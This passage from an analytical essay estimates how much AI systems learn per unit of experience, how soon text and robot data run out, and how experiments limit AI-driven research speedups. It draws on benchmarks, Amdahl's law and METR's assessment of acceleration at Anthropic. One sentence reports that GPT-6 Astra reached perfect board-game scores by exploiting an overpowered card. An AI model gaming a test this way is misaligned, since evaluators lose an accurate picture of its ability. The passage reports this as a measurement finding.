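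Systems that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it reduce the experience needed the most. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It substantially outperformed earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It did badly at games that need long exploration with few rewards, scoring 100 points in Private Eye against a person's 70,000.

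Byrnes objects to counting only real practice. AlphaZero, for example, learned from 40 million games against itself. If a later version played only 100 real games and simulated the rest internally, he would still regard the 40 million as the important number. People can also rehearse mentally, but they pay little attention to their senses while doing so, so rehearsal replaces other experience. In the conversion to years, imagined practice therefore increases the amount learned per hour of real experience, but it draws on the same computing budget as the copies.

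### A board game as a test of learning on the job

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has trained models play an obscure board game repeatedly to measure directly how efficiently they learn. In this card-based game, a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. The part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays it ten times, and its score is the better of the last two attempts. The model's weights don't change, so it can carry lessons forward only in its notes and in summaries of its earlier work.

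Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), which reported the first results, found no sign of improvement in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even over 30 attempts. The models tended to keep using the same few decks of cards, although the choice of deck could double the achievable score. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

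For a human baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and let them play for up to 60 hours. Two dropped out. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21.

Epoch AI measures a model's learning by comparing its score after eight practice games with its score in a separate run of only two games, where it must do its best from the start. This separates learning from initial ability. People can't start afresh, so Epoch AI compares their last two games with their first two. This may exaggerate human learning, because the players knew their early games didn't count.

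By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other frontier models had gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly in more than half its attempts, but Epoch AI found that it did this by exploiting one overpowered card, which the test now bans. Ou then reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

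These results support a far better exchange rate than 50,000 to one for learning within a task. If a model gains almost as much as a person from the same number of games, the rate is close to one to one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds support from a different test, in which models must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Its overall score was 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its earlier reasoning.

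So far, the evidence for this better rate covers hours or days of practice, not years. Ten games of Earthborne Rangers take a person 20 to 40 hours, and Epoch AI stopped running 18-game tests because the extra games made little difference. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* covers longer periods, with 134 tasks that each last at least 12 hours. *EdgeBench* (2026) explains that models usually solve short tasks from memory, so a test of learning needs long ones. Performance follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time, so gains eventually level off. Learning speed has doubled about every three months across model generations.

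Even at a one-to-one rate for each copy, a million copies don't necessarily learn a million times as much as one. If a million copies each played ten games of Earthborne Rangers at human speed, together they would gain between 2,300 and 4,600 years of experience, about as much as in the day Steinhardt describes. But each copy would learn roughly what a person learns from a week of full-time play, and most of their notes would probably contain the same advice.

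## Where the data for so many years would come from

Even a model that learned as much from each hour as a person does would stop learning once it had nothing new to read. A million copies running at human speed need 2,740 years of new material every day.

### Text as reading time

One way to measure a supply of text is by how long a person would take to read it. Suppose a large language model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. At 300 words a minute, one person would need about 71,000 years to read them without a break. If a million copies of the model split the text and read at the same speed, they would finish in 26 days.

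Published estimates of reading time vary partly because they assume different numbers of reading hours per day. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reports a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that reading 10 trillion tokens would take 170,000 years. He assumes a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day; reading around the clock would take 57,000 years. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives a later LeCun estimate of 400,000 years for all the text on the internet, which he puts at about 10¹⁴ bytes. At six bytes a word and the same reading speed and hours, that much text would take 380,000 years, so his two estimates are consistent.

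Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train models that handle both. He cites a November 2024 post on X by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Goldberg refers to "commonly-accepted metrics" for converting words and images into time but doesn't specify them. In an interview published a week later in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said he had calculated the figure himself and that it covered text alone.

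Reading 300 words a minute without a break for 100,000 years is equivalent to 21 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a text-only training set. It is unclear how much time, if any, the 100,000-year figure allows for images.

### When public text runs out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text that developers can use for training. They counted only text of sufficient quality and allowed for repeated training on the same text. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. One person would need 1.4 million years to read 300 trillion tokens, and a million copies of a model reading at the same speed would need about 17 months.

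Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on much more text than is optimal for their size. Potter cited the estimate in *How to Train Your Robot* in October 2026 and put the largest training sets at tens of trillions of tokens. Potter (2026) also cites Epoch AI's finding that training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a set of 20 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion, the size of the stock, in two years, and a set of 90 trillion would reach it in less than one. The stock would then run out between late 2027 and late 2028.

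Training would continue after that date. The news site Silicon Canals describes the forecast as one of "diminishing novelty", because a model can train on the same books again, but they contain no new human observations. Developers would have to get models to learn more from each token, buy private text, use other kinds of data or have models write new examples.

### What a million conversations add

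A chatbot's users write something new every day, so Steinhardt's million conversations could in principle add to the stock. How much they add depends on how closely they resemble one another. Statisticians have a formula for observations that overlap. If *N* observations have an average correlation of ρ with one another, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they reveal an average only as accurately as

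*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent observations would. With a correlation of 0.01, a million conversations are worth 100 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.001 they are worth about 1,000. Adding more conversations can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ.

The formula applies to lessons that are averages, such as what answer length people prefer. A developer can learn that from a few thousand varied conversations and gains almost nothing from the rest. But more conversations can keep adding unusual facts. Suppose half of the million conversations repeat 1,000 common questions and each of the others covers a unique subject. Together they cover 501,000 subjects, so about half of the material is new. The next day, the developer learns nothing from the common questions, but the unusual half is still new if its subjects don't recur.

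But averaging a million copies' updates dilutes these rare lessons most. The amount of new experience also depends on how much of the text users write. If half of the conversations are new and users write a tenth of the words in them, only a twentieth of what the copies process is new. A million copies would then get 137 years of new experience a day instead of 2,740.

### The robot data gap

Robots have no archive comparable to the web. Goldberg argues that they need recordings that combine video with motor commands, the instructions that move each joint. The most direct way to make these recordings is teleoperation, in which a person uses remote control to guide a robot through a task such as folding a towel. Eight hours of this work produce eight hours of data. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

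The largest teleoperation dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data, which many operators had collected in less than a year. He estimated that YouTube held 35,000 years of video, but video doesn't include motor commands, and nobody can reliably recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. His YouTube estimate is probably far too low. According to *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, an overview by the investment firm Wing VC, people add about 300 million hours of video to YouTube every year, which is 34,000 years, or nearly as much as Goldberg's estimate for the whole site.

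Goldberg concluded that, at the rate data was then being collected, it would take 100,000 years to produce a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT. He was illustrating the size of the gap rather than forecasting, and he went on to suggest how companies could close it. Collection rates have already changed a great deal. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in one year, or about 11 years of data. At this rate, the gap would take about 8,800 years to close. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a training centre in Beijing with more than 150 robots had delivered nearly 30,000 hours by September 2026.

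Recording people instead of robots is much faster. The robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings when it announced its first large model in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Five months later, in April 2026, its *GEN-1* reported half a million hours, or 57 years, recorded by people wearing cheap devices. Generalist was therefore adding about 63 years of data per calendar year. At that pace, it would need 1,600 years to reach 100,000 years of data.

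Even that assumes the pace stays constant. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA had a million hours of human demonstrations, or 114 years, by November 2026. *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a post by the data-labelling company Labellerr, describes a series of open first-person video collections growing from 10,000 hours to about a million between November 2025 and April 2026. If a collection of 114 years grew tenfold each year, it would pass 100,000 years of data in three years.

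Such growth would need a lot of people. A hundred thousand years is 877 million hours, which about 440,000 people wearing cameras could record in a year of full-time work. Companies have begun to hire for this kind of work. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a start-up that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical tasks. The start-up says its customers include three leading AI companies.

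Whether this closes Goldberg's gap depends on whether recordings of people count. NVIDIA's recordings track the head and hands, which helps engineers translate the movements to a robot's arm. But O'Shei notes that video of human hands doesn't capture the forces at each joint, the sense of touch or the limits of a particular gripper. Developers therefore add a small amount of robot data at the end of training. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of movements recorded without a robot, then refined it on data that included 7,200 hours from real robots.

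Generalist's results suggest that a robot may need far less than 100,000 years of data for simple work. After training on the half million hours of human activity, GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. It averaged a 99% success rate on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. The previous model averaged 64%, and models trained without the human recordings averaged 19%. GEN-1 fell short of 99% on some other tasks, and the general-purpose robot Goldberg had in mind would have to do far more than fold boxes. His comparison also assumes that a year of robot data teaches as much as a year of reading, which nobody has shown.

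Goldberg himself proposes building robots that are commercially useful at one job and saving the data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages, or about seven seconds of data per package. The packages differ, but the task hardly changes, so the data is likely to be much less varied than 22 years of a person's life.

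The world's whole supply of robot data is tiny by the standards of a million copies. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an estimate of about 500,000 hours of high-quality data and describes a company that hopes to collect a million by the end of 2026. Li cites another investment firm's figure of about 300,000 usable hours. The table shows how quickly a million copies would exhaust each supply at human speed:

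| Supply | Years of experience | Time for a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| All usable public text | 1.4 million | 17 months |
| Text for one large model (15 trillion tokens) | 71,000 | 26 days |
| One year of YouTube uploads | 34,000 | 12 days |
| NVIDIA's human demonstrations | 114 | 1 hour |
| High-quality robot data worldwide | 57 | 30 minutes |
| Ambi's package sorting | 22 | 12 minutes |
| Largest teleoperation dataset, August 2025 | 1 | 32 seconds |

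Existing hardware processes video faster than anyone collects robot data. NVIDIA says its software can prepare 20 million hours of video for training in two weeks. At that rate, the world's 500,000 hours of robot data would take a little over eight hours.

### Simulated years

A simulator can supply practice without a physical robot. Engineers write a program that calculates how a robot and its surroundings move, run thousands of copies at once, and train a model on the results. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the company Skild AI trained its model first on drills based on human movements, then on more than 140 years of simulated football against itself, before it played with real robots. Fitting 140 years of play into one month would take about 1,700 simulated robots running at normal speed, or 170 running ten times faster.

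A robot can learn about the real world from years of simulated practice only as far as the simulator is accurate. If the simulated floor has the wrong friction, more practice makes the robot better at moving on a floor unlike the real one. Engineers can vary the friction during training so the robot learns to cope with a range of surfaces, but the range has to include the real one.

Legged robots can cope with such errors fairly well when walking. They touch the world mainly through their feet, and if one foot slides a little further than expected, the robot can often correct itself with the next step. Small errors matter more when a robot handles objects. Goldberg explains that the contacts between a gripper and an object change constantly, that materials bend slightly, and that friction depends on microscopic details of the surface. These are hard to measure and even harder to model. An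 error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Simulators have improved since he wrote that. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) reports that researchers now use simulators to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Docca was writing for NVIDIA, which makes simulation software, and parts with known shapes are easier to model than laundry or food. Even so, the report is evidence against any claim that simulation works only for movement.

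*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how far simulation, combined with other sources, could go toward supplying 2 trillion useful tokens, the size of an early open language model's training set. Because robot video is very repetitive, the post counts only one useful token per frame, at ten frames a second. One robot working without a break would then need about 6,300 years to collect them. The post multiplies this by ten to allow for wasted time and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.

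It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots, with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for each year of robot data, and divides 70,000 by 1,000, by 10 and by 10 again to get 0.7 years. The last step is wrong because one year of robot data plus ten of simulation and ten of video make 21 years, not 100, so the fleet would need about 3.3 years. That still fits the post's conclusion that a wealthy company could do it in a few years. But, as the post acknowledges, this depends on the three kinds of data teaching different things. If the hard part is how a gripper touches an object, only the robot data may help much.

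### Whether shortages would stop rapid progress

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides data shortages into three kinds. A shortage of *quantity* means too little data of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of *quality* means too few examples that show a skill done well, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems. A shortage of *coverage* means some skills don't appear in the data at all. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

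Hours measure only the quantity of data, not its variety. Mopping floors takes up 47% of Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a set of 120 hours of first-person video. Another hundred hours of mopping would nearly double the collection but add almost nothing to the range of activities it covers.

Forethought, a research organisation, focuses mainly on a "software intelligence explosion", which would begin when AI systems could do AI research about as well as people. They would improve their own software inside a data centre, and each improvement would help them make the next one sooner. Forethought accepts that data shortages could delay the start. There is plenty of computer code to train on, but little data that shows good judgement about which experiments to run.

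Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter little once the explosion has begun, because better software gets the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. The other two shortages would slow progress. Current models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI invented a replacement, the only literature on it would be a few papers by the inventor, which would not be enough for a model that needs many examples. Data quality would also become harder to improve. Developers can now pay experts for better examples, but once AI surpassed the experts, it would have to produce better examples than any that existed.

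Forethought argues that neither problem would prevent acceleration, because each lengthens every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If shortages make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion.

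The conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If it doubled at each stage, the same three improvements would take 12 months each and progress would not accelerate. Forethought's reason to expect a constant handicap is that every new technique starts without a literature, but later techniques could still be harder to learn from scratch.

Forethought also expects AI researchers to invent a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's. Of its assumptions, this one matters most for the rest of the economy, because AI could then learn a job from recordings of people doing it. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would collect 300 years of experience in four months. These must be working years, since that much full-time work comes to about 670,000 hours, or 76 calendar years. The recordings for one occupation would exceed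 the estimated world supply of high-quality robot data in August 2026.

Forethought argues that such a method is possible mainly because people have one. It also argues that learning methods transfer between subjects much better than trained models. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered both games, and the Transformer, developed for text, proved useful for images, sound and robot control. Developers could therefore find a method by testing candidates on many kinds of digital work, then check it on some physical tasks. The recent models that learned a board game from ten attempts and their own notes offer modest support for this, though they practised for hours rather than years.

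The most serious objection is that the trend behind the forecast may not reflect more sample-efficient learning. Forethought extrapolates from the falling amount of computation needed to reach a given ability, but considers it quite plausible that much of this gain came from better data. It is also unsure how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, and whether training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as a person. If better data explains most of the past gains, then extending the trend assumes a growing supply of good data, which is running short. The human brain proves that an efficient method exists, but we can't infer from it how long AI researchers would take to find one.

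Forethought answers that there are several other routes, including better learning from the material a model is given, practice on examples the model writes for itself, and a wide search for entirely new methods. Only one has to work, which makes eventual success more likely. But the forecast depends on a method arriving during the explosion, and having several routes doesn't establish when one will work.

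Companies might also refuse to record their staff, as many already forbid suppliers to train AI on their documents. Forethought suggests that an AI developer could pay for the data with shares or train a separate model for each company that only that company could use, though these would learn more slowly. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

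## Experiments that do not run faster when thinking does

Some facts are not recorded anywhere until someone runs an experiment to find them. Thinking faster does not make a cell culture grow faster, so a machine that can do thousands of years of thinking in a day may still spend most of a project waiting for results.

### Thinking time and waiting time

Amdahl's law applies to faster thinking as well as to extra workers. The share of a project that researchers spend waiting, *w*, takes the place of the share that must run in sequence. If thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

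1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 60 days of thought and 40 days of waiting for results. The table uses some of the speeds from earlier in the discussion, including Steinhardt's 5 and 125 times human speed:

| Thinking speed | Days of thought | Total days | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 times human | 12 | 52 | 1.92 |
| 26 times human | 2.3 | 42.3 | 2.36 |
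| 125 times human | 0.5 | 40.5 | 2.47 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 40 | 2.5 |

At 26 times human speed, the machine could do three years of thinking in those 42 days, but the project needs only 60 days' worth. A conversion based on capacity would count all three years. The machine can use its spare capacity on other projects while it waits, but none of them will finish in under 40 days if they have the same delays.

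For a project to go ten times faster, waiting must take up less than a tenth of it. Mathematics easily meets that condition, because a proof doesn't require waiting for cultures to grow or patients to respond. Medicine, which often requires both, is at the other extreme. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours.

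### A trial with a year of follow-up

Suppose a drug trial takes 24 months: six for design and analysis, six for recruiting patients and twelve for following the last patient recruited. Instant thought would remove only the six months of design and analysis, so the trial would take 18 months, making it a third faster.

Running trials in parallel produces more results in the same time. Ten 18-month drug trials take 18 months if they run at once and 15 years if they run one after another. But if the second trial depends on the result of the first, it can't start until the first one ends.

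Researchers can sometimes avoid that wait by testing every possible next step in advance, but the number of tests grows very quickly. Suppose they must choose among ten doses, then among ten partner drugs to go with the best dose, then among ten schedules for the best pair. Making one choice at a time takes three rounds and 30 groups of patients, while finishing in one round requires testing all 1,000 combinations. With 200 patients per group, the number of patients rises from 6,000 to 200,000.

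Enrolling more patients can also shorten a single trial that counts events. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack et al., 2020) describes a trial of more than 43,000 people that began in late July 2020. By mid-November, 170 of them had caught the disease, 162 of whom had received the placebo, enough to show that the vaccine worked. A trial with a tenth as many people would have taken far longer to reach the same number of cases. But adding volunteers could not have shown in four months whether protection lasted a year.

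Researchers can also save time by measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome of interest, but this can mislead them. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer deaths. In 1991, Echt and colleagues reported that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

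### Where the waiting comes from

Biological and chemical processes often have a fixed duration. A mouse takes about three months to be born, mature and produce the next generation, so a breeding programme of ten generations takes two and a half years. Money doesn't help much, since a hundred breeding pairs take as long as one.

Other experiments are quick to run but must wait for equipment. If a telescope can make 100 observations a year and faster thinkers submit 10,000 good proposals, 9,900 will have to wait. Money does help here, because a funder can build a second telescope, although construction takes years. Better judgement also helps, because the choice of which 100 proposals to run matters more when there are so many.

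Computing experiments are the easiest to speed up. An AI researcher testing a training method needs chips that colleagues also want, and the experiment's length depends on how many chips it gets and how efficient its code is. An AI system can improve the code, but it cannot shorten an experiment on mice that way. Training still requires a long series of updates in sequence, so it would take some time even with unlimited chips. The AI copies that do the thinking also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August.

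### Needing fewer experiments

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, but a better researcher may need fewer experiments. Geneticists who want to move one gene into another strain of mouse traditionally cross the animals for about ten generations. By checking genetic markers and breeding only from the most suitable offspring, they can get a similar result in about five, which cuts the project's length by about half even though each generation takes as long as before.

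Reasoning can also turn a sequence of tests into a single round. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples, exactly one of which is infected. Testing them one by one could take 999 tests. Splitting them in half and testing one half, then repeating with whichever half contains the infection, takes ten tests in sequence. The laboratory could instead give each sample a ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools. The first pool contains a little of every sample whose first digit is one, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. The laboratory then tests all ten pools at once. Writing a one for each positive pool and a zero for each negative pool, in order, gives the number of the infected sample.

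No method can work reliably with fewer than ten tests, because each test has two possible results and nine tests can distinguish only 512 cases. A machine with information about which samples were more likely to be infected could use fewer tests on average, but that information would have to come from earlier observations.

The time that better thinking would save depends on how long discoveries are possible before anyone makes them. Patel describes an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented the Transformer two years before its publication in 2017. Many researchers had already identified its main component, attention, as a way to pass information across long sequences and train in parallel. If Douglas is right, researchers spent those two years working out how to combine the ideas, and faster thinkers could have saved most of that time.

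Simulation can replace an experiment when a program predicts the result well enough. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in minutes to hours, while a laboratory may take months or years to determine it. But DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. It is much less useful for predicting things those structures contain little information about, such as what a drug will do to a whole patient. A simulation of a robot hand is likewise less reliable when nobody has measured the friction the hand will meet.

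### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a forecast that allows for these delays. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of thinking in a calendar year. Amodei expects the copies to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

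The difference comes from what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much more a task yields when the people doing it are smarter. He lists five things that limit these returns. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and few new measurements. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very intelligent forecaster can't predict them far ahead. The last two limits are the laws and habits that restrict what people will allow, and the laws of physics.

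Amodei thinks AI will gradually find ways around most of these limits. It could develop a test on cells that replaces one on animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work. This has some statistical support, since the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But if doctors want to know the drug's effects after a year, they still have to follow patients for a year.

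Under Amdahl's law, thinking at 100 times human speed makes biology ten times faster only if waiting takes up no more than about 9% of the time the research now takes. Waiting seems to take up a larger share of drug development, where trials last years, unless AI removes many of the trials or shortens them. Amodei's forecast therefore depends heavily on his claim that intelligence can find ways around the delays.

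In a note to the essay, he explains why he doesn't expect a 100-fold gain. Experiments and hardware have an unavoidable delay, and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. He was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, because many lines of research could go on side by side. On this view, waiting sets a minimum time for any chain of discoveries but no fixed limit on how many chains run at once, so no single multiplier can describe both.

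His later statements are more about AI research than biology. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. A month before the interview, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without help. Patel now similarly expects automated AI research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

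### The multipliers in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, estimates how much such automation would speed up research. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. The scenario gives a multiplier at each stage for algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how well a company uses its chips. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

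| Date in the scenario | AI workforce | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, as an assistant | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed | 4 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed | 50 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 1.5 million top programmers working at human speed by March 2027, but its research goes only four times faster. AI 2027 attributes this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns from more coding. If coding took no time, a fourfold speedup would mean that everything else had taken up a quarter of the original schedule.

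By September in AI 2027, the workforce is equal to 15 million researchers at human speed, each better than any person. The multiplier has risen to 50, and a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps it from going higher. Even 50 is a lot to assume, because the part of the schedule that faster thinking can't shorten must have fallen from as much as a quarter to at most 2%. Agent-4 would have to choose its experiments well enough to do without most of them. These multipliers are forecasts, and companies now have some measurements to compare with them.

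### Measurements at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for research. Assuming coding agents write code of the same quality and length as before, a researcher's output more than doubled in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree. A reader's comment on Kwa's note works through the strictest case, in which each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If that work takes half of a researcher's time, instant coding can at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would mean either that other work previously took an eighth of the time or less, or that much of the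 new code contributes less than the old.

Workers' own estimates show a similar gap between speed and results. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had increased their speed by a median of three times, but the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measures how fast the models themselves improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

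The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the latest year contained about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

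METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration. If the speedup is 1.9 times, as estimated, AI adds about 0.7 of the old rate and other causes add about 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of those causes. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

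The index measures progress from all sources, whereas the multiplier in AI 2027 covers only algorithms, so these figures need converting before they can be compared with the scenario. If half of all progress comes from algorithms and the other half from compute that is growing no faster than before, a total of 1.9 implies that algorithms are improving 2.8 times as fast, close to the scenario's figure for January 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also puts the measured pace several months ahead of the scenario.

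The released models alone are weaker evidence of lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts that they also fit a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. The case rests partly on unreleased models, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much it strengthens the case. Scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum, which makes recent growth harder to measure.

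The finding matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the results show that it already has.

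### Google DeepMind's finding

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own research. AI is automating some components of the work, but people are still involved in those components.

Amdahl's law shows how both findings can be true at one company. Suppose AI fully automated a tenth of the work and the rest took as long as before. Overall speed would rise by at most 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11), and by less if people had to check the AI's output.

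The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He may have meant only that AI helps with parts of the work, a point also made in the October report. The pace may also have changed between the report and the interview.

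### Whether scarce compute limits the gain

If AI keeps adding researchers much faster than companies add chips, the number of experiments companies can run may limit progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for help worth as much as having every employee do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, a fourfold acceleration of this kind at Anthropic is very unlikely. Even employees who worked four times faster would make four times the progress only if their experiments kept up.

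Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of chips. If companies respond by using 2% more chips per employee, σ is 2, and if they don't change the mix at all, σ is 0. A standard formula for research output, with *L* for the amount of thinking and *K* for the computing power available for experiments, is

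output = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The halves give the two inputs equal weight at the start, which is an assumption. If *K* stays fixed and σ is below 1, output can never grow by more than a factor of 2<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>, however much thinking is available. At σ = 1 or above there is no limit. (At exactly 1, output is the square root of *K* × *L*.)

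| Elasticity σ | Gain from 1,000 times as much thinking | Gain from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | no limit |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, for a project that spends half its time waiting. Higher values describe research in which more thinking can partly make up for missing experiments, for instance through better choices about which ones to run.

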